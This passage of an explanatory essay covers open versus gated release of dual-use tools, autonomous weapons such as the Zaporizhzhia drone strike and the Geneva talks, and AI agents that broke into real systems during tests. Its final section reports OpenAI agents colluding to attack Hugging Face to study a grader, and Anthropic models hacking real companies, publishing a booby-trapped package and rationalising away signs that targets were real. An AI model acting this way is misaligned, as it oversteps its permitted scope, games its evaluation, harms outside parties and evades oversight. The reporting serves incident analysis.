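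The signatories had never defined a weapon, so two groups in the company disagreed about whether the sale was compatible with the promise. The promise still gave the staff something to hold their managers to, and they could use it because Boston Dynamics had not yet handed over the robots.

### Righetti and Boulanin's roadmap

Pledges by a few companies don't cover the thousands of researchers who put robot software online. Righetti and Boulanin propose four kinds of action for the whole profession.

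The first is education. Most engineering students never learn to consider how others might misuse their work, and universities that teach ethics often keep it apart from the technical courses. Righetti and Boulanin would have students discuss misuse and cybersecurity while designing a robot. A single lecturer can start doing this without anyone else's agreement.

They also want to reward people for assessing risks. Funders could require an assessment before they pay for a project, journals could review it as a contribution in its own right, and professional bodies could supply checklists. Awards would be easier to arrange than compulsory standards.

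Third, the profession would control access to risky material in proportion to the danger. Low-risk work would face no checks, medium-risk work some and high-risk work stricter ones, while the main journals and websites would reject anything in an "unacceptable" category. In biology, bioRxiv and medRxiv, two websites for early versions of research papers, already screen submissions for threats to health and security.

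The last part is a set of red lines, uses that the profession agrees not to support. Righetti and Boulanin expect agreement to be difficult, because states have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and remain divided. They suggest that individuals and companies begin by stating which uses they would refuse to support.

Nearly all of this happens before release. It could reduce the number of dangerous tools that spread, but it would not let a maker recall one. It also relies on people being willing to take part, and one research group can undo the others' restraint by publishing its code elsewhere.

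### The case for open release

Openness lets engineers check whether a result is true. If a laboratory says that its robot can cross rubble, others can run the published code on their own machines to test the claim. They also find faults that the authors missed, which is especially important in software that keeps an aircraft in the air. In 2024 someone tried to hide a back door in XZ Utils, a program distributed with the Linux operating system. Righetti and Boulanin cite this as a warning about the security of open projects, but an outside engineer exposed the back door because he could examine the software.

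Published research also reaches people whom no company would have served. The US Army paid for much of the research behind today's robot dogs, and the researchers published it. Ben Katz, who worked on MIT's Mini Cheetah robot, described its actuators (the motor units that move the legs) in his thesis. Within six months, Chinese companies were selling copies online. Katz had expected no market for them, and he now credits their availability with much of the progress in robotics. Unitree later sold a robot dog for $1,600.

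The same openness helped produce the robot that carried a rifle on Chinese television. Yet none of the American robotics researchers who spoke to Reuters wanted to keep such work secret. They wanted the United States to get better at turning it into products.

Open tools can also protect people from whoever controls the closed ones. In 2022, DJI stopped doing business in both Russia and Ukraine, treating the country under attack the same as the attacker. No one could cut Ukraine off from ArduPilot in this way, because it is open-source. A small state that depends on a foreign company's servers needs that company and its government to stay friendly. Closing research would not disarm large armies, which can pay for their own. Righetti and Boulanin themselves worry that laboratories, companies or governments could use rules on risky material as an excuse to hide work that ought to be public.

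### The case for gating some releases

Advocates of gating can accept all of this, because they want to restrict only a small part of what people publish. They mainly argue that publishing something dangerous is a worse mistake than holding back something harmless, because the maker can't take it back. A maker who holds back something harmless loses a year's benefits but can still publish it the next year.

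Scrutiny and reproducibility don't always require a public download. Twenty independent laboratories with access to a program for coordinating attack swarms could test it thoroughly, and farmers and rescue teams would lose little if nobody else had access. The argument for restricting access is much weaker for basic flight control, which farmers and rescue teams need.

The case may become stronger as robots use large AI models. Righetti and Boulanin warn that a general model able to control many kinds of robot takes less engineering to misuse than older software, because the user doesn't have to understand how it works or adapt it to a particular machine.

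Restricting access to a tool, like banning it, achieves little if something nearly as good is already free. Anthropic tested how well AI models could work out where people live from a week of anonymised tweets. The median error was 20.1 km for its best hosted model and 26.4 km for the freely available Kimi K3, so restricting the hosted model would barely slow down a stalker. When the models had to work out where a photograph was taken, the errors were 37 km and 385 km, so a restriction would make far more difference. That gap may not last, and a restriction that delays misuse by a year is useful mainly if potential victims or their governments use the year to prepare.

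### What a maker can still do after release

The table compares the main kinds of tool, with hardware divided according to whether it needs the maker's network.

| Tool | What the maker can still do | How users escape the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that works offline | Update its maps, refuse repairs and further sales | Stay offline, change the firmware, buy through a third country |
| Terminal that needs the maker's network | Disconnect it or restrict its speed | Register it under a false name |
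| Open code | Refuse help, leave functions out of later versions, sue if the licence forbids the use | Keep or alter an existing copy |
| Open-weight model | Stop distributing it, withhold the next version, sue over its terms | Keep a copy and remove the safeguards |
| Hosted AI service | Block requests, close accounts, withdraw the model | Open a new account, keep what the model has already produced |

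Premise 3 is nearly true for open code and open-weight models, only partly true for ordinary drones, and false for anything that stops working when its maker disconnects it. An offline drone is harder to limit than a hosted AI model, so hardware is not always easier to control than software.

A drone company could build drones that cannot take off without permission from its servers. Mountain rescuers could not fly these drones in a valley with no signal, and no owner could fly them if the company went bankrupt or its government ordered it to switch them off.

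## Drones that select their own targets

Some of the drones that Russia has launched at the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia carry a camera and a small computer but no antenna. After launch, neither the manufacturer nor the soldiers who launched the drone can redirect or recall it. People apparently chose each drone's target in Operation Spider's Web, but a soldier who launches an autonomous weapon leaves part of that choice to the machine. Such weapons therefore directly test premise 4, that a tool that chooses its own actions can do harm that neither its maker nor its user chose.

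### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Diplomats have argued over the wording of the definition for years. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can meet this description even if a person has set the parameters of its targets, and even if it only destroys property. It need not use AI, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

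The group agreed on its final wording in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a system should be judged by what it can do, not by the purpose its designers had in mind. The chair also said that soldiers who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets themselves, but if they tell the weapon to attack tanks in general, the weapon selects which tank.

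Judging by capability can give odd results. The US government's *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the same talks, describes a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. The US military calls the missile semi-autonomous if the operator identifies a tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and find one. Judged by capability alone, it would be autonomous both times. Capability is a sensible test for a rule about which weapons an army may own, because an inspector can't see how soldiers will use a missile next year. But who controlled a particular attack depends on what the soldiers left to the machine.

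| Case | What a person decides | What the machine decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | The target and the route to it | How to stay stable | An FPV drone |
| Guidance to a locked target | The target | How to reach it | An FPV drone that steers itself at the end |
| Selection inside a set area | The area, the time and the type of target | Which object to attack, and when | The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that hunts radars |
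| Unrestricted search | Whether to launch it | Where to look, what to attack and when | None confirmed |

Russia and Ukraine both widely use drones that can guide themselves to a locked target. The pilot selects a vehicle on the video feed, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last stretch, when a hill or a jammer may cut the signal.

Weapons that select targets within a set area predate the current boom in AI. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) describes defensive systems that fire by themselves when an attack comes too fast for people to respond. It also describes loitering weapons, which circle until they find a target. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), by the law professor Aurel Sari and published by the Lieber Institute, explains how the Harpy selects targets. People decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, store the signals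 of known radars in the weapon, and set how close a match must be. The Harpy then flies to an area, even if nobody knows of a particular radar there, compares the signals it detects with the stored ones, and dives on a match. It breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

A search can cover one car park for ten minutes or a whole province for a day, so there is no sharp boundary between searching a set area and unrestricted search. The experts' draft deals with this by asking states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It also asks them to ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human involvement, and that it can be switched off or will disable itself.

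### Land mines

A land mine is hard to place in the table. The soldier who lays it chooses the spot but not the victim, and may have gone home years before someone steps on it. In that respect it resembles a weapon that selects targets inside a set area, but with a tiny area and almost no time limit. Yet a mine doesn't identify or select anything in the ordinary sense. Its fuse reacts only to pressure, so a farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier.

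The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not apply to mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives less weight to how sophisticated the machine is. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people, wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines.

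Soldiers could therefore give up control over whom a weapon kills long before image-recognition software existed. Unlike a mine, a drone with such software can search for people who have stayed well away from the front, and it may be able to tell them apart from soldiers.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six Molniya drones, small Russian aircraft that look like model planes, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away, and two men aged 41 and 48.

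Kramer (2026), in the New York Times story *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and left its software to choose the exact target once it was close. The software most likely chose propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise, but the drone never reached them.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian investigators, officers and drone experts who examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. They found no antennas, and none of the drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. The drones contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers made by the American chip company Nvidia. The contents were not encrypted, so investigators could see stored pictures of the terrain, which helped the drone stay on course, and code that showed which types of object it would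 attack.

The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was flying the drones, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The computer and the terrain pictures may have been used only for navigation. The case for target selection depends mainly on the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs what they were. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian news site's summary of the story, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in how foreigners see these weapons, though inventing details that Nvidia might contradict would have been risky.

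Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. But in November, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cited a report by the German news agency DPA that experts saw no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use.

Part of this disagreement is about words. People chose the petrol station, and if the station was the target, the drone only had to find its way there. But if the target was a tank, the operators had named a type of object and the drone had to pick one, which makes it autonomous on the UN chair's reading. Even then, the drone had only a very small area to search, so it was closer to a drone with a locked target than to a Harpy roaming over a coastline.

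### What the two makers and the army controlled

Nvidia lost control over how its Jetson Orin was used. It told The New York Times that the product was a consumer-grade computer for "students, developers and startups", and that it does not sell it in Russia. Resellers sell it there for a few hundred dollars, and investigators have found the modules in several types of Russian weapon. Nvidia is in much the same position as the hobbyists who wrote ArduPilot. Although it is one of the richest companies in the world, it could not keep track of a cheap part after the first sale.

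The Russian military, by contrast, chose to give up control of the drone. Pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, and a drone without a radio link needs no pilot near the front and has no signal to jam. It may also hit more accurately than a weapon that flies to fixed coordinates. According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukraine was testing its own in Crimea. There are no reports of deaths from the Ukrainian drones there.

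The strike supports premise 4 only in part. Nobody seems to have chosen the wall, or perhaps even the three victims. But local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at pumps and tanks at petrol stations, as well as at recruitment centres. Anyone who sends explosives to a petrol station in a city can expect to kill the people there. A human pilot might also have hit the wall, or might have missed it and set fire to the propane.

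A drone that attacked an ambulance after its operators sent it to attack military vehicles would be a better test of the premise. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called the Zaporizhzhia drone "a preprogrammed tool", and the evidence so far suggests that it was carrying out its users' plan badly rather than following its own.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

People had announced the first autonomous killing once before. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting there in 2020, when forces allied to the Tripoli government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that dives at its target and explodes, among the lethal autonomous weapons used in the pursuit. It said these weapons could "fire, forget and find", meaning they could attack without a link to an operator.

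The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, or show that one had selected its own target in a particular attack. Many news outlets nevertheless reported that a robot had hunted down and killed a person by itself. The manufacturer, STM, maintained that an operator has to give the order. Two years later, *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative*, an Associated Press report in The Independent, still found no confirmed case of a country's combat robots killing entirely on their own.

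The soldiers in Libya may have flown their drone by hand even if it could select targets, so the capability alone doesn't show that they gave up any control. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much more specific and includes a date, an address, named victims and recovered code. But it comes from one side in a war, while the Libya evidence comes from a UN panel, which was an outside body.

### The fear of losing control

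Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told The Daily Telegraph, "Humanity is losing control, in my opinion, however subjective it may be". He was talking about the current phase of development and the combination of AI with unmanned machines. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* notes that Brovdi also urges Ukraine's allies to build drone forces faster. He knows these weapons as well as anyone, but he gives little argument for his warning, and he was wrong when he predicted in September 2024 that Ukraine's drones would stop needing human pilots within six to eight months.

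António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the November conference in Geneva that letting fully autonomous weapons kill would cross "a moral red line". If a machine should never decide to kill a person, this objection applies even when the weapon picks the right target.

The Red Cross is more concerned that a soldier who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when or where. A soldier who fires a rifle, by contrast, knows roughly where the bullet will go. Software trained on examples may also fail in an unfamiliar scene, as the coin-collecting agent did when researchers moved the coin.

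The ICRC would prohibit only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A warship will still be a military target an hour after a drone is launched, but a civilian bus that has been carrying soldiers may have gone back to carrying commuters, and a drone sent to destroy it could kill them. The difficulty is greater with people, because a soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be wounded or trying to surrender.

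Sari argues that the Red Cross's legal reasoning, taken to its conclusion, would make all autonomous weapons illegal, which is not what the Red Cross proposes. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the particular thing they are about to strike is a lawful target. Even if rocket launchers are lawful targets, someone has to check that this vehicle is a rocket launcher and not an ice-cream van. The Red Cross holds that people, not machines, must make the legal judgements, so users must be satisfied when they activate a weapon that every strike it might make will be lawful. But if the weapon finds the vehicle after launch, nobody could have checked that vehicle beforehand.

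Sari would let a machine carry out part of the check if the operator can predict how it will do so and account for it afterwards. The weapon could also require a person's approval before striking, which slows it down, or break off when a case is too hard for it, which makes it less useful. The Red Cross could reply that if the area is small enough and contains only warships, the operator can in practice answer for every possible strike. Both positions permit a Harpy over an empty stretch of sea but rule out, at least with today's software, a drone that hunts for people in a town. They differ most over what better machines might be allowed to do.

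### The case for weapons that can tell targets apart

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American weapons company Anduril, thinks critics should compare autonomous weapons with existing weapons such as land mines. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky* reports that he told a TED audience in April 2025 there was "no moral high ground" in a land mine that can't tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour. In his view, a weapon with some intelligence could at least spare the bus. Some experts go further and want AI to be mandatory in future weapons, since a bomb or an artillery shell can't identify what is beneath it.

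Luckey sells such weapons, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. If an army is going to attack a column of tanks anyway, and must use either shells or a drone that reliably ignores ambulances, the drone is better for everyone except the tank crews. The case for the drone is weaker if the army could instead use one with an attentive pilot. The argument also doesn't justify mines, which most countries have banned because they can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a critic could accept it and still want to ban both mines and drones that select their own targets.

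Whoever sets the targets for a weapon that can recognise a school bus can use that ability to spare the bus or to attack it. If the Ukrainian account is correct, the drones in Zaporizhzhia had learned to recognise propane tanks, and that ability did not protect the people at the petrol station.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposes building moral limits into drones. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could distinguish civilians from combatants or avoid disproportionate harm. He has since changed his mind, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, citing his interview with The Guardian. He now thinks that because warfare is getting faster, people will inevitably supervise drones without approving each attack, and that generative AI makes it possible for drones to follow a moral framework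 that people have designed.

In Omand's scheme, six variables describe a drone's decision. Before a mission, an operator weights each one and sets limits, such as the proportion of civilians to expect around a target. The drone then applies these settings when it has only seconds to decide. Omand believes its decisions could be more ethical than a human's, because people under that much pressure are likely to cause more harm to bystanders. He does not want to remove human oversight altogether.

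Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, called the idea ridiculous and dangerous. In his view, AI only processes data and cannot judge whether someone is a civilian or whether a military gain is worth a life. He may be right about judgement in the full sense, but Omand could reply that a machine only needs to make fewer fatal mistakes than a frightened 20-year-old with three seconds to decide. Trials could test whether it would, by showing people and machines the same confusing scenes.

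Trials could not settle who chooses the settings. A careful army might tell its drones to break off an attack if there is any sign of a child, while another might give civilians no weight. Omand's scheme would give a conscientious user back some of the control over behaviour that autonomy takes away, but it would not stop an army that wants to hit petrol stations. Omand has also held senior posts in defence companies and advises an investment firm that backs cybersecurity companies, though his earlier commission reached the opposite conclusion.

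### The talks in Geneva

Some companies set their own limits. Anthropic, for example, refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons. But most of the debate over common rules has taken place at the UN, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the talks began in 2014.

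The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block the rest. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Fortune (2021) that the review conference that year had been "a complete failure". The expert group held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on the elements of a possible agreement, and left open whether it would be legally binding.

The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September 2026. The report includes the definition and affirms that human judgement and control are needed to comply with the law. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes how Russia, the United States and some other countries had weakened the text. The final version dropped references to ethics and to the design and development of the weapons. It also dropped references to predictability, reliability, traceability and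 explainability, a month after the Red Cross urged states to keep them.

Before November's review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules. They feared that the weapons would spread before the diplomats had finished. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria also warned that the law would become weaker if each country interpreted it for itself. Campaigners wanted binding rules partly to prevent a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

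The United States wanted five more years of expert work on a non-binding document. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports the US reasons, given in a working paper of 4 November. The paper argued that existing law already covers these weapons, that governments can update guidelines faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that joined it. It also argued, like Luckey, that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. The point about speed is fair, since a treaty written around the drones of 2026 could soon be out of date, but guidelines are also easy to ignore.

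Russia likewise saw no need for new restrictions, and held that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. India agreed that the group should continue its work, but did not want rules to hinder legitimate research or stigmatise the technology. It pointed out that countries face different threats. A country with a hostile neighbour could be worse off with a ban that the neighbour ignores than with no ban.

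The number of countries on the other side depends on the question. Around 100 wanted binding rules soon, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 that favoured a binding agreement in principle. In October, 163 voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. None of these majorities could outvote Russia or the United States in Geneva.

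The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. According to Yeni Şafak, some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The expert group will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The agreement also fell short of what the United States had asked for, which was five years and a document that would definitely not be binding.

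Supporters of a treaty could now leave the convention and write one without the countries that object. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention had produced only weak limits. Most of the world joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 five European countries that feared a Russian attack gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty. South Africa and South Korea argued in September for keeping the talks on autonomous weapons under the convention, so that the countries with the largest armies take part. A separate treaty could be much stricter, but it would probably not bind Russia, whose army sent the drones to Zaporizhzhia.

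## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests

The worry that a machine might do harm nobody ordered is much older than the drones in Zaporizhzhia. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. People took this to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener thought they might be too slow, even if they could eventually understand everything the machine did, just as a driver can react too late to avoid hitting a wall.

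He also warned that a machine may pursue the purpose people give it even if they meant something else. In a story he retold, a man uses a magic monkey's paw to wish for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Similarly, an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output could go bankrupt by making more bottles than he can sell. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, he argued, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

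Some of Wiener's evidence came from an IBM draughts program that learned from the games it played. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat Arthur Samuel, the man who had written it. Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer has specified. Apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people have put in comes out. To think otherwise, he wrote, is to believe in magic, or to believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

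Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified".

The two men disagreed less than their tone suggests, because Wiener's warning doesn't require a machine with a will. A chauffeur whose only order is to reach the airport by noon may decide to drive through red lights, a subsidiary intention that may horrify the passenger. The two men disagreed about whether people can rely on the steps a machine takes towards a goal they gave it.

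### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Starting on 7 July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular flaw, and OpenAI intended each to work alone. The test's creators estimate that the intended method can't work on 30 to 40% of the programs, so many agents had an impossible task.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They first got into its systems early on 11 July, and by the next morning they had reached private database records and private code repositories. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, wrote the report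 and spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

The investigators inferred the motive mainly from the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. Agents with impossible tasks still wanted to pass. They had found a forbidden way to get the right answers, but expected an automatic grader to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the grader worked. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up the grader to check the agents' methods, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

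Many agents knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One noted that the attack fell outside the intended scope, then went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join because it judged the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. No agent alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered doing so.

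Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which might explain this, but training was outside the investigation's agreed scope.

OpenAI had already had a warning. In late June, agents had gained administrator access to one of its internal systems and were using it to leave each other messages. After their activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused several tests, dealt with the weakness and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. It then restarted the tests, and within about a day new agents were communicating with each other.

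The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about what they did. METR traced a sample of the messages back to the agents that wrote them, but it had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sort the motives and did not check the results closely. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The other, an unreleased research model, accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and the investigators could not question it because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

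### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, each a single attempt by a model at a task. The review found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic does not say in how many runs Claude came across a real company, so this rate is not the chance that Claude will attack one when it does. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same test and hit the same victim.

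In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found runs with internet access that the review had missed, and among them a fourth incident from January. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look. The three models in the original review behaved differently once they had signs that their targets were real.

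| Model | What it did | What it wrote about the target | How it responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company whose name resembled the fictional one and took user data | It was real, but (in at least two of four runs) part of the exercise | Carried on in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it | It might be real, but was probably simulated | Carried on, and entered a security company's database |
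| Internal research model | Lost its intended target, looked for others and broke into one company's systems | It was part of a replica of the internet, until the model recognised a real company | Stopped |

Mythos 5 made the greatest effort. It needed an account to publish the package, and at one point it tried to get money for a phone number so it could open the account. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because it took the computers' date of 2026, which was correct, as proof that someone had staged the scene.

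In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the test, but the command for ending it did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, but also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

### Accident, false belief or wrong goal

Human error made the incidents possible. Anthropic believes none of its four would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The Opus 4.6 case fits this explanation best, since a working way to end the test would probably have stopped the run. The research model might also have stopped much sooner, because when Anthropic replayed its run with an added instruction that it could end a broken test without penalty, the model gave up every time within four steps of finding that its target was gone.

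An open connection explains how a model could reach a stranger's computer, but not why it broke in. Suppose a company hires someone to test the locks on an empty office and gives him the wrong address. Nobody would blame him for opening the door, but he should leave when he sees people at their desks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions there too.

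To test whether the models had sincerely misunderstood where they were, Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. Extra proof that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, which had already said it was real. Its mistake was about permission. In the unaltered replays, it went on to probe or attack the company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, nearly all of it just reading, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

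Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for only 1% of its actions. In replays of the moment when it was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unmistakable statement that it was dealing with the public internet stopped it from publishing the package as planned, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated place to publish it.

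Mythos 5's statements about its surroundings had some influence on its actions, but the task seems to have influenced those statements. It is unclear whether the model "believed" any of them. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that the operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic describes this effect as not large.

Mistaken beliefs explain even less about the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were wrong about the grader, but many of them had correctly written that Hugging Face was off limits.

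The remaining possibility is that the models had learned to pursue the wrong thing. In training, developers reward a model for completing tasks. If it can complete some of them by cheating, it may learn to pursue the reward by any means, much as the coin-collecting agent learned to go to a place. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks that models could cheat on. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, that model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked.

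That experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic looked for a single cause in Mythos 5's training and did not find one. Milder forms of the same biased reasoning appeared during training but did not become more common over time.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a job can't be done. It released the other version because employees found it much more usable, although it had scored slightly worse on safety tests. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model.

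A wrong goal therefore explains more of the behaviour than human error or false belief, but it has the least direct evidence. It would explain why models at two companies kept going when a task was impossible and the remaining routes led to other people's computers. All three explanations are compatible. The people who built the tests left a way out, the models had learned to value success too highly, and in some runs a convenient false belief removed the models' last reason to stop.

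### How Anthropic's account changed

On 30 July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure (a harness is the software that connects a model to its test). It said Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

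By 31 August, Anthropic was describing an operational failure and two faults in the models. The models may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

In September Anthropic withdrew its strongest claim about what Claude believed, saying that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own account. The case in which the research model recognised a real company and backed off also became less reassuring. When Anthropic replayed that run from the point of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

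Each revision made Anthropic's models look worse, which is a reason to take the later account more seriously. But Anthropic designed the experiments and used AI models to grade most of the results. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

The September account also reports that newer models did severe harm less often. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These percentages are probably too high, since an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models did harm only when they had written that the setting was fake, which was true this time.

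### Wiener and Samuel after the incidents

The incidents support Wiener's point about purpose more clearly than his point about speed. OpenAI wanted to learn how well its agents could exploit particular flaws, but the agents pursued a passing grade. Unlike the monkey's paw, which takes wishes literally, the agents understood OpenAI's instruction that only the specified flaw counted, and looked for a way round it. More careful wording would not have been enough, because the agents' training had apparently taught them to pursue something other than what OpenAI wanted.

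The agents' speed mattered at Hugging Face, where they did most of their damage within a day and the company did not lock out the last of them until 13 July. In Anthropic's tests the bigger problem was that nobody was watching, so even a much slower machine would have escaped notice. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, which was ample time for a person to step in, but Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident.

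The evidence better supports Wiener's prediction that people might understand a machine's work only long after it had finished. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing to analyse a few days of activity, and its investigators still could not read enough of the records to check all of the AI's findings.

These incidents are consistent with Samuel's argument, because none of them required a machine to have a will. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the tasks they had been given, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of an attempt to pass a test. In his 1981 comments, Samuel endorsed a view Wiener himself had held in 1952, that the dangers of machines are "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Setting impossible tasks, leaving a connection open and rewarding cheating in training are all human shortcomings of this kind.

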